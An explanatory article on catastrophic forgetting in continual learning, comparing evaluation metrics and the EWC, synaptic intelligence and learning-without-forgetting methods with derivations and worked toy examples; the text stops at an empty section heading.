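# The stability–plasticity trade-off in continual learning: replay, regularisation and generative replay compared

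## What stability and plasticity mean and how they are measured

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. A task is any learning problem with its own data, such as telling handwritten zeros from ones or detecting one kind of attack on a computer network. A neural network that has learned one task well and then trains on a second often loses almost all its ability on the first, sometimes within a few training steps. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

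Stability is how well a model keeps its performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity is how well it learns a new one. The two conflict when a network is trained on tasks in sequence. Keeping the weights fixed would prevent forgetting, but it would also prevent the network from learning the next task. Chen and Liu (2018) write in *Lifelong Machine Learning* that a model that is too stable cannot learn from future data, while a model with plenty of plasticity undergoes large weight changes and forgets.

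Most proposed remedies penalise changes to the network, mix stored examples of old tasks into the new training, or generate imitations of the old examples. Which of them looks best depends a good deal on the measure used.

### How a new task overwrites an old one

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are wrong. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this thousands of times. When the loss covers only the new task's data, nothing in the procedure preserves what the network learned on the old task.

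Forgetting can occur in a model with only two weights, such as one that outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Suppose task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Starting from zero, gradient descent on A raises both weights equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), which solves A exactly. Only $w_1$ affects the output for B, so training on B then lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5. The model now gets B right, but its output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5 because $w_1$ had contributed half of it.

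The weights (0, 1) solve both tasks, and gradient descent finds them when it trains on both tasks' data together. The model therefore had enough capacity to learn both tasks, and it forgot A because A's data was no longer available when it trained on B. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) makes the same point about full-sized networks, which can learn both tasks from interleaved examples even if they forget under sequential training.

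Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. A small training step on one example changes the loss on another by an amount proportional to the dot product of their gradients. If the dot product is positive, learning one example helps the other (transfer), and if it is negative, learning one harms the other (interference). In the toy model, the conflict begins at the second step on B. By then the output for A has fallen below 1, so gradient descent on A would increase $w_1$, while gradient descent on B would decrease it.

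Giving each task its own weights would prevent interference between tasks, but it would also prevent transfer, because a network needs shared weights to apply what it learns from one example to the next.

### The early history

Van de Ven and colleagues recount that Hinton and co-workers speculated in 1986 that forgetting would be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. Three years later the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen tested this idea by training a network on arithmetic. French (1999) describes the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of work ("connectionist" was the usual word for neural-network models of the mind). The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, such as 1+1 and 9+1, until it got all of them right. Then it trained on the 17 "twos"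 facts. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of the ones right.

McCloskey and Cohen compared forgetting in a neural network with forgetting in people, using a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood. Volunteers learned pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs fairly gradually. A network trained on a closely matched task forgot them abruptly, which is why this kind of forgetting is called "catastrophic".

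Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models that studied items one after another. He also found that the models' ability to tell studied items from new ones fell or fluctuated with further learning, instead of rising steadily as one would hope.

French treated catastrophic forgetting in neural networks as an extreme form of the "stability–plasticity" problem, a name that van de Ven and colleagues trace to Stephen Grossberg's work of 1982. Any model of memory faces this problem, because it must be sensitive to new input without being severely disrupted by it. French attributed the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also makes these networks useful. He also described "weight cliffs" in the space of possible weights, where even a small move destroys earlier learning. The toy model above has no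 such cliffs, so it understates the damage a small weight change can do.

### Tasks, baselines and three settings

Most experiments compare methods with two baselines. The lower baseline is usually sequential fine-tuning, which trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. The upper baseline is usually joint training on all tasks' data at once, which is by definition not continual learning.

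Between those two, the difficulty depends heavily on what the model has to work out for itself at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, separated three settings that earlier papers had often mixed up. Their running example is split MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the split version cuts it into five tasks of two digits each: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The same five tasks, in the same order, make three different problems. Suppose the test image is a 7:

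| Setting | Does the model know the task? | The question it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Is this a 6 or a 7? |
| Domain-incremental | No, and it need not find out | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? |
| Class-incremental | No, and it must work it out | Which of the ten digits is this? |

In the domain-incremental version, the model in effect always decides whether a digit is even or odd, even as the images change from task to task. In the class-incremental version, it must also separate digits that never appeared in the same task, such as 1 and 7.

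The three settings differ greatly in difficulty. Sequential fine-tuning ends with an average accuracy of about 87% in the task-incremental setting, 59% in the domain-incremental setting and 20% in the class-incremental setting. A model that recognised only 8s and 9s would match the class-incremental figure. In the task-incremental setting, van de Ven and colleagues note, a separate network for each task would remove forgetting altogether. Low forgetting there is therefore a notable achievement only if the method also uses few resources or gains something from sharing between tasks.

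### The accuracy matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed an evaluation procedure that many later papers have kept. Each time the model finishes a task, it is tested on held-out examples from all $T$ tasks. The results form a square table $R$, in which $R_{t,i}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after training up to and including task $t$. The diagonal entries $R_{i,i}$ give the accuracy on each task just after training on it. Entries below the diagonal give the accuracy on earlier tasks, and entries above it give the accuracy on tasks the model has not yet trained on.

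Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{T,i}$$

Most papers report average accuracy as their main result, but it doesn't distinguish forgetting old tasks from failing to learn new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that has forgotten its first task and learned its second, scoring 0% and 100%, has the same average as a model that scores 100% and 0% because it kept the first task and learned nothing new.

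Backward transfer is the mean change on each earlier task between the moment the model learned it and the end of the sequence:

$$BWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

Negative values mean forgetting. Positive values mean that later tasks improved earlier ones, which does happen but not often.

Average forgetting is a close cousin, from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It compares the final accuracy on a task with the best accuracy the model ever had on it before the last task:

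$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left(\max_{t<T} R_{t,i} - R_{T,i}\right)$$

If accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four successive tasks, backward transfer for that task is −0.2, the change from 0.7 to 0.5. Average forgetting is 0.3, the drop from the peak of 0.8 to 0.5. Since the peak is never below $R_{i,i}$, the accuracy on a task right after training on it, average forgetting is always at least as large as backward transfer with its sign flipped. The two are equal when accuracy on each task peaks right after training on that task. This is common, but methods that store old examples can be exceptions because they keep training on earlier tasks.

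Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, and it is the usual measure of plasticity:

$$LA = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_{i,i}$$

Forward transfer looks above the diagonal. It asks how much better than an untrained network the model does on a task it has not yet trained on, with $b_i$ the accuracy on task $i$ at random initialisation:

$$FWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} \left(R_{i-1,i} - b_i\right)$$

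This measure only makes sense when tasks share the same classes, as in the domain-incremental setting. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) points out that a model cannot do better than chance on classes it has never seen.

Intransigence, also from Chaudhry and colleagues, measures the failure to learn. For task $k$ it is

$$I_k = a^*_k - R_{k,k}$$

where $a^*_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained jointly on the data of tasks 1 to $k$. High intransigence means the model learned the task worse than it could have with all the data to hand. A negative value is possible, and it means that learning in sequence actually helped.

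In class-incremental learning, the model chooses between two answers when it first learns the digits 0 and 1, but among ten by the end of training. Some of the drop in accuracy on those digits would occur even if the network had forgotten nothing, because there are more classes to choose from. A backward transfer of −0.2 in this setting is therefore not equivalent to −0.2 in the task-incremental setting.

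### One identity

Final average accuracy, backward transfer and learning accuracy are not independent. Multiply the definition of backward transfer by $T-1$:

$$(T-1)\,BWT = \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} R_{T,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} R_{i,i}$$

Now add $R_{T,T}$ to both sums. It cancels, so the equation still holds, and both sums now run over all $T$ tasks. The first is $T$ times the final average and the second is $T$ times the learning accuracy. Divide by $T$ and rearrange:

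$$LA = A - \frac{T-1}{T}\,BWT$$

Final average accuracy equals learning accuracy plus the average change in accuracy since each task was learned, which is usually negative. Readers can therefore calculate learning accuracy from a paper that reports final average accuracy and backward transfer, even if the paper doesn't state it.

This is useful with older papers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network, without protection against forgetting, on 20 tasks made of MNIST digits rotated by different angles. With one pass over each task's data, the final average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With two passes they were 0.49 and −0.25, and with five passes 0.43 and −0.40. The identity gives learning accuracies of about 0.61, 0.73 and 0.81. Increasing only the number of passes made the network much better at each new task but worse overall by the end, which illustrates the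 stability–plasticity dilemma.

The average change in accuracy depends on the denominator, which therefore needs checking. For unprotected training on rotated digits, Riemer and colleagues report a learning accuracy of 58.82%, a change of −5.44 points and a final average of 53.38%. The first two figures sum exactly to the third, without a factor of $(T-1)/T$, so Riemer and colleagues averaged the change over all 20 tasks and counted the last one as zero.

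### A worked example

Consider two invented learners on the same three tasks. Each row gives the accuracies after one more task.

| After training on | Pliable learner: tasks 1, 2, 3 | Rigid learner: tasks 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | .95 | .95 |
| Task 2 | .60, .95 | .93, .70 |
| Task 3 | .40, .65, .95 | .92, .69, .62 |

For the pliable learner, the final average accuracy is (.40 + .65 + .95)/3 = .667. Accuracy fell by .55 on task 1 and by .30 on task 2, so backward transfer is −.425. Learning accuracy is .95, and the identity holds because .667 + ⅔ × .425 = .95. The rigid learner's numbers are calculated the same way.

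| Measure | Pliable | Rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | .667 | .743 |
| Backward transfer | −.425 | −.020 |
| Average forgetting | .425 | .020 |
| Learning accuracy | .950 | .757 |

The rigid learner never learned tasks 2 and 3 properly, and it did worse on the third than on the second. Only learning accuracy shows this, because the rigid learner's forgetting was about a twentieth of the pliable learner's and, in this example, its final average was also better. If joint training reached .97 on every task, the rigid learner's intransigence would be .27 on task 2 and .35 on task 3, and the pliable learner's would be .02 on both.

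A forgetting score doesn't measure whether a model learns new tasks. In the most rigid case, where all the weights are frozen after task 1, backward transfer is exactly zero, which indicates no forgetting, even though the model has learned nothing since.

The same problem occurs in real experiments. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), describes "floor effects", where a method that never mastered the early tasks has little to forget, so its backward transfer looks good. To address this, the paper reports the share of tasks the model learned to a set standard and measures forgetting only on those. With the standard set at .80, the pliable learner above meets it on all three tasks and the rigid learner on one.

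Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that raw forgetting has misled comparisons between models of different quality, because it depends on initial accuracy. They use the relative drop instead, so a fall from .95 to .76 and a fall from .50 to .40 both count as 20%. This correction is sensible, but it still favours the rigid learner because it doesn't penalise a model for learning little. The relative drops average about 45% for the pliable model and 2% for the rigid one.

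Backward transfer can also make a method look good when it learned little in the first place. Riemer and colleagues ran a test in which each of 50 alphabets was a task. One method they tested was Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory, which stores old examples and blocks updates that would worsen performance on them. It had the highest backward transfer, +14.19 points, but its final accuracy was only 18%. Its learning accuracy, the average accuracy on each task just after training on it, was 3.86%. Riemer and colleagues' own method had a smaller backward transfer of +6.11 points but a final accuracy of 75%.

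Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, extended a model of brain scans across four groups of patients in turn, freezing the parts that mattered most for earlier groups. In the configuration where the input format also changed, their method's peak forgetting was 0.87 decibels on a measure of voxel-by-voxel fidelity, against 11.56 for elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights. But its final average on structural similarity, another measure of image quality, was lower, at 0.616 against 0.810 for elastic weight consolidation and 0.802 for plain sequential fine-tuning. The team suggests that freezing made the model less able to adapt, and adds that structural similarity was also the training loss, which may have helped the less constrained methods.

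Some papers combine stability and plasticity into one score. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) defines stability as 1 + backward transfer and takes its harmonic mean with a measure of plasticity. If learning accuracy is used as that measure, the pliable learner in the worked example scores .72 and the rigid one .85. A single score fixes in advance how much old tasks count relative to new ones, and the appropriate weighting might reasonably differ between a hospital and a spam filter.

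### Other ways to define plasticity

Learning accuracy is simple, but it depends on how hard the tasks are and how good the model was at the start, so it needs a baseline. According to *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), studies measure plasticity by the speed of learning, the performance after a fixed amount of training, or the performance relative to a freshly initialised network. The last is the natural measure of "loss of plasticity", a separate phenomenon in which long training leaves a network less able to learn anything new.

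*Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) argues that the field treats plasticity as secondary, and proposes measuring how quickly a model adapts to a task from a few examples. Hetherington and Seidenberg used a similar measure in early work that French reviewed. They timed how long a network took to relearn what it had lost, and often found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly. Later work found that not everything a network forgot could be relearned so quickly.

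Another definition counts plasticity as the gain on a task from training on it. Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, use

$$P = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j,j} - R_{j-1,j}\right)$$

and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a near relative, the gain over the model's zero-shot accuracy (its score without any training on the task). Banerjee and colleagues also compute stability a little differently. They work out backward transfer after every task from the second onwards and average the results, which gives −.39 for the pliable learner instead of −.425. The identity above does not hold for that averaged figure.

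The gain isolates what training contributed, but it gives a lower score to a model that was already good at the task. Suppose two models both reach .95 on a new task, one starting from .50 and the other from .90. Their gains are .45 and .05, so by this measure the first is nine times as plastic, although the second is at least as useful at every moment.

Adding forward transfer to the gain shows why. The term $R_{j-1,j}$ cancels:

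$$P + FWT = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j,j} - b_j\right)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the model's accuracy after training and the accuracy of a randomly initialised network. For a given accuracy after training, each point of forward transfer therefore lowers measured plasticity by one point. Forgetting can even raise measured plasticity, because a model that has lost skills needed for the next task starts that task with lower accuracy and has more to gain. The effect is largest in domain-incremental problems, where every task is the same problem on different data and a good model may already perform well on a new task before training on it. Intrusion detection is one example, since every task is to classify traffic as normal or an attack.

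## Penalising change: elastic weight consolidation, synaptic intelligence and learning without forgetting

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI) and learning without forgetting (LwF) are well-known regularisation methods. They add a penalty to the training loss that discourages changes harmful to old tasks, without freezing the network. EWC and SI penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks, while LwF penalises changes in the network's outputs rather than its weights. None of the three requires stored examples from old tasks.

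### The case for keeping no old data

The old training data is often unavailable. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) give the example of a household robot that arrives with object-recognition skills and then has to learn the objects in its new home. The original data may be proprietary, too cumbersome to reuse, or never recorded. Even when it is available, storing part of it raises privacy concerns and a small sample may be biased, as Liu and Chang (2026) note in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*.

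Penalising changes to the weights can also save memory. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced EWC in the DeepMind paper *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, objected that replaying old examples requires a store that grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A weight penalty can work with a fixed amount of extra storage. It also changes little else about training, since it only adds a term to the loss.

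Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew on neuroscience too. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow, and they stay enlarged while the mouse learns other things. Erasing those synapses erases the skill. If brains protect old skills by making selected connections harder to change, a neural network might do the same with selected weights. The approach is also mathematically plausible because a large network has many weight settings that perform equally well on a task, so a good solution to the new task probably lies near the solution to the old one.

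### Deriving the EWC penalty

EWC uses probability theory to estimate how much each weight matters. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct labels, so minimising it means searching for the weights $\theta$ that make the data most probable. A Bayesian treatment instead keeps a distribution over weights, and uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior (the distribution before seeing the data) into the posterior (the distribution afterwards).

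For task A followed by task B, with data $\mathcal{D}_A$ and $\mathcal{D}_B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B) \;\propto\; p(\mathcal{D}_B|\theta)\times p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A)$$

Here $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Taking negative logarithms turns the product into the sum of the loss on task B and $-\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A)$, apart from a constant. The old data appears only in the second term. The posterior from task A is now the prior for task B, and if we could store it exactly, we could discard the old data without losing information. Storing an arbitrary distribution over millions of weights is infeasible, so EWC stores an approximation.

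Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, spells out the steps. Training on A ended at weights $\theta_A^*$, where $-\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A)$ has a minimum. The slope there is zero, so near that point the function looks like a bowl:

$$-\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_A^*) + \text{constant}$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how steeply the bowl rises in each direction. This step, the Laplace approximation, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on $\theta_A^*$.

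Second derivatives are expensive to compute. If the network predicts task A nearly perfectly, though, $H$ is close to $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of old examples and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. (This ignores the prior that held before task A, as EWC does.) Its diagonal entries are

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[s_i(x,y)^2\right]$$

evaluated at $\theta_A^*$. To compute one, take an old input $x$, draw a label $y$ from the network's own predicted probabilities, and measure $s_i(x,y)$, the rate at which the log-probability of that label changes with weight $i$. Then square the result and average over many inputs and labels.

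For a network of a million weights the full matrix has a million million entries. EWC keeps the million on the diagonal and sets the rest to zero. The training loss for task B is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffness $\lambda F_i$. Hence "elastic".

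The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The derivation gives $\lambda = N_A$ if $\mathcal{L}_B$ is a sum over examples, or $N_A/N_B$ if it is an average, which is 1 when the datasets are the same size. In practice researchers tune it. Huszár notes that the Laplace approximation tends to understate uncertainty about the weights when data is finite, so tuning $\lambda$ gives better control than setting it from the sample size. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 in one experiment. Tuning $\lambda$ for the best final accuracy requires held-out examples from the old tasks, which weakens the claim that the method needs none.

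### Two small examples

Take a single weight $\theta$. The old loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$, with its optimum at 0, and the new loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, with its optimum at 1. Both have curvature 1. EWC minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$$

and the answer is $\theta = 1/(1+\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Final weight | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | .500 | 0 |
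| 1 | .5 | .125 | .125 |
| 9 | .1 | .005 | .405 |

With $\lambda=0$ this is sequential fine-tuning, and with $\lambda=1$ it is joint training. Raising $\lambda$ increases stability but reduces plasticity. No value of $\lambda$ gives good performance on both tasks, because a single weight cannot be 0 and 1 at once.

With a second weight, EWC can solve both tasks. Let the old loss be $\tfrac12a^2$ and the new loss $\tfrac12(a+b-1)^2$, and start at the old optimum (0, 0). Fine-tuning raises $a$ and $b$ equally and stops at (.5, .5), where the new loss is zero but the old loss is .125. EWC penalises changes only to $a$, because the old loss does not depend on $b$. It therefore ends at (0, 1), where both losses are zero, for any $\lambda$ above zero.

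If we penalise both weights equally with $\lambda=1$, the result is (⅓, ⅓) and each loss is about .056, so neither task is solved. Other values of $\lambda$ don't help, because the two weights always end up equal and can't reach (0, 1). The benefit of EWC in this example comes entirely from identifying which weight to protect.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on successive versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed way. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier versions. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the second version properly, while EWC retained the first and learned the second. When two tasks were very different, their Fisher values overlapped little in the early layers, which suggests that the network used separate weights for them there, although they still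 shared the layers near the output. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, likewise found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

The more ambitious test in the original paper used ten Atari games, drawn from 19 that a single-game agent could play at human level. The agents trained on each game repeatedly, in random order. Each game counted for at most 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Agents trained without a penalty stayed below 1 in total. EWC agents learned to play several games but did not match ten separately trained networks. They also used components besides the penalty, including a module that recognised the current game, some weights reserved for each game, and a separate buffer of recent experience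 for each game. The Atari result is therefore stronger evidence that EWC works as part of a larger system than that a penalty alone is enough.

### Synaptic intelligence

EWC measures importance once, at the end of a task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure it throughout training, using quantities that training already computes.

When a training step changes weight $k$ by a small amount $\delta_k$, the loss changes by about $\sum_k g_k\delta_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient. Each term is one weight's share of the change. Adding up a weight's shares over the whole of training on a task gives its total contribution to the fall in the loss:

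$$\omega_k = -\int g_k(t)\,\theta_k'(t)\,dt \approx -\sum_{\text{steps}} g_k\,\delta_k$$

This is a path integral, taken along the route the weights followed. The minus sign makes contributions to lowering the loss positive. Summed over all the weights, the $\omega_k$ equal the total drop in the loss.

A large contribution can come from a steep loss or from a long journey, and only the steepness matters for protection. SI therefore divides by the squared distance the weight moved during the task, $\Delta_k$:

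$$\Omega_k = \sum_{\text{old tasks }\nu}\frac{\omega_k^\nu}{(\Delta_k^\nu)^2+\xi}$$

The one-weight case shows why this is the right divisor. If the old loss is $\tfrac12h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$ and training moved the weight a distance $\Delta$ to reach $\theta^*$, the loss fell by $\tfrac12h\Delta^2$. Dividing by $\Delta^2$ leaves $\tfrac12h$, half the curvature, regardless of where the weight started. The loss on the next task is

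$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + c\sum_k\Omega_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

where $\tilde\theta_k$ is the weight at the end of the previous task and $c$ plays the role of $\lambda$. With $c=1$ and no damping, the penalty in the one-weight case is exactly the old loss.

The damping term $\xi$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when a weight has barely moved. Zenke and colleagues set it to 0.001 in one experiment and 0.1 in another. The running sum $\omega_k$ changes at every step, while the importances $\Omega_k$ and the reference weights change only when a task ends, after which $\omega_k$ is reset to zero.

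For a quadratic loss with many weights, the measure recovers the diagonal of the Hessian (up to the same factor of a half) if the weights do not interact or if the loss curves in only one direction. Otherwise it does so only on average over random starting points, and a single run can be off. In the extreme case, a weight starts at its ideal value and never moves, so its measure is zero and it gets no protection, even if changing it later would ruin performance on the old task.

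The first experiments gave each task its own output layer. On split MNIST, accuracy on the first two tasks fell to chance without the penalty and dropped only slightly with it. On ten shuffled-pixel versions of MNIST, SI came close to joint training and was comparable to EWC. Zenke and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, followed by five tasks of ten classes each from the similar CIFAR-100. After all six tasks, the penalised network was more accurate than the unprotected one on every task except the last, which the unprotected network had just learned. On the later tasks it also matched or beat networks trained from scratch on one task alone, so in that case protecting old knowledge helped the network learn new tasks.

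### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem constrain a network's outputs directly, arguing that many small weight changes can add up to a big change in the outputs. Van de Ven and colleagues call this functional regularisation. In their 2024 review, they suggest that it may work better than penalising weight changes, because the relation between a deep network's weights and its behaviour is so complex that estimating any one weight's importance is very hard.

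Constraining the old outputs seems to require old inputs. LwF uses the new ones. Suppose a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object must learn to classify rooms. It has shared layers, used by every task, and an output layer, or head, for the old task. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Run every new image through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the 1,000 old classes. A photo of a kitchen might get 40% "refrigerator" and 20% "microwave".
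2. Add a new head for the room classes, with random weights.
3. Freeze the shared layers and the old head, and train only the new head until it settles. Li and Hoiem call this the warm-up.
4. Train everything together, so that the new head predicts the correct room and the old head still gives the recorded probabilities.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_o\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \mathcal{R}$$

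where $\mathcal{R}$ is ordinary weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights. The term for the old task is a distillation loss, which trains a model to reproduce the outputs of another, here its own earlier version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i y'_i\log\hat y'_i, \qquad y'_i = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded probability of old class $i$, and $\hat y'_i$ comes from the current probability $\hat y_i$ in the same way. The temperature $T$ makes small probabilities count for more. With $T=2$, the value Li and Hoiem chose, recorded probabilities of .90, .09 and .01 become about .70, .22 and .07, so the network has to preserve more of how it ranked the wrong answers as well as its top choice. Other reasonable measures of similarity gave nearly the same results, though. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021)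 kept $T=2$ and gave the old and new losses equal weight, following the original advice.

The evidence for LwF comes from experiments that add a small dataset to a network already trained on a large one. When a network trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs was then trained with LwF on 5,717 images of everyday objects, it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet. LwF also usually beat fine-tuning on the new task, apparently because preserving the old outputs reduces overfitting. It was faster than joint training because each new image passes through the shared layers once to compute both losses.

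The warm-up accounts for part of the retained accuracy. When Li and Hoiem added a task of telling 200 bird species apart, fine-tuning ended with an ImageNet accuracy of 50.9% with a warm-up and 42.5% without one, while LwF ended with 54.7% and 53.5%. The random new head evidently causes much of the forgetting in fine-tuning, so a comparison that omits the warm-up makes LwF look better than it should.

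### Gradients that vanish at the optimum

The two-weight example works only if the Fisher information is computed with labels drawn from the network's own predictions, as in the definition above. A common shortcut, the "empirical Fisher", uses the correct labels from the dataset instead. At the old optimum in that example the output is exactly right, so the gradient and the empirical Fisher are both zero. The penalty vanishes, and EWC ends at (.5, .5) like fine-tuning. Zenke and colleagues raised this objection to the empirical Fisher in 2017 and argued that their path integral has the advantage of still recovering the curvature.

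Classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Liu and Chang trace it to the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus the true label. When the network gives the correct answer with 99% confidence, this gradient is −0.01 and its square is 0.0001. An example therefore adds less to the measured importance the better the network has learned it. The true Fisher information for the same logit is $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099, about a hundred times larger. It also shrinks as confidence grows, but far more slowly.

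So this criticism applies mainly to the shortcut. The original EWC paper did not specify how it computed the Fisher information, but van de Ven and Tolias later learned that it used the true version. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) found that two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use an even cruder method, which sums the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so that gradients of opposite sign cancel. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, the exact Fisher reached a final average accuracy of 84.9%, the empirical Fisher 83.3% and the batched version 83.4%, against 69.5% with no penalty. Computing the exact version on just 500 old examples gave 84.6%.

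Those gaps are modest, and choosing $\lambda$ is a bigger practical problem. On split MNIST every version reached about 99% at its best setting, but the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A value copied from another paper may be useless if that paper computed the Fisher information differently.

Liu and Chang instead flip the sign of every logit, but only while measuring importance. With three classes and logits of 5, 0 and 0, the correct class has a probability of .987 and a squared gradient of about .0002. After the flip, its probability is .003 and the squared gradient is .99, so the weights behind a confident correct answer get strong protection. On a sequence of four vision-and-language tasks, the flip cut forgetting on the second task from 91% to 27% of what training had gained, with almost no change in how well the network learned each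 new task. Some of the improvement in their image-classification tests may come from a weak baseline, because those tests ran on PyCIL. The flipped quantity no longer approximates the curvature of the old loss, so the Bayesian derivation doesn't justify it.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, explains the fault without using curvature. Suppose we want to keep the loss on every old example unchanged. To first order, a weight change $\delta$ alters the loss on an example by $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is that example's gradient. Squaring this and averaging over the old examples gives exactly the empirical-Fisher penalty. An example with a tiny gradient therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, even though later training can still make the network forget it.

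By the same reasoning, examples the network gets badly wrong should dominate the importance estimates. Wiest trained small networks on data with 5% of the labels flipped, and the mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance. Dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output reduced their share to 5%. The correction raised final average accuracy on ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). On a benchmark of language tasks, the corrected method and EWC performed about equally well.

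### What the diagonal leaves out

Better importance values for individual weights do not help when a task depends on a combination of weights. The toy model that showed how forgetting happens is an example. Training on task A leaves its weights $(w_1, w_2)$ at (.5, .5). Task B then requires $w_1=0$, and (0, 1) solves both tasks.

The old loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-1)^2$. Lowering $w_1$ does not change the loss on task A if $w_2$ rises by the same amount, and the full Fisher matrix captures this in its off-diagonal entries. A penalty that uses the full matrix leads to (0, 1). The diagonal version discards those entries and penalises each weight's movement separately, so $w_2$ never leaves .5. With $\lambda=1$, $w_1$ ends at .25 and both tasks are off by .25. No value of $\lambda$ gives the shared solution. EWC succeeded in the earlier two-weight example because the old task there depended on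 only one weight.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one Atari game. As expected, noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly. But noise confined to directions that should not have affected the output did as much harm as noise concentrated on the low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident that some weights are unimportant, and that this is probably its chief limitation.

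Van de Ven and colleagues describe one remedy, a Kronecker-factored approximation that keeps some of the interactions between weights and is still practical to compute. But even the full matrix would describe the old loss only near the old optimum. Wiest objects that, in both the original and improved versions, a single fixed matrix averages over all the old inputs, so it can understate the importance of weights that matter for only a few of them, and it goes out of date as the network's weights change.

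### Penalties that pile up

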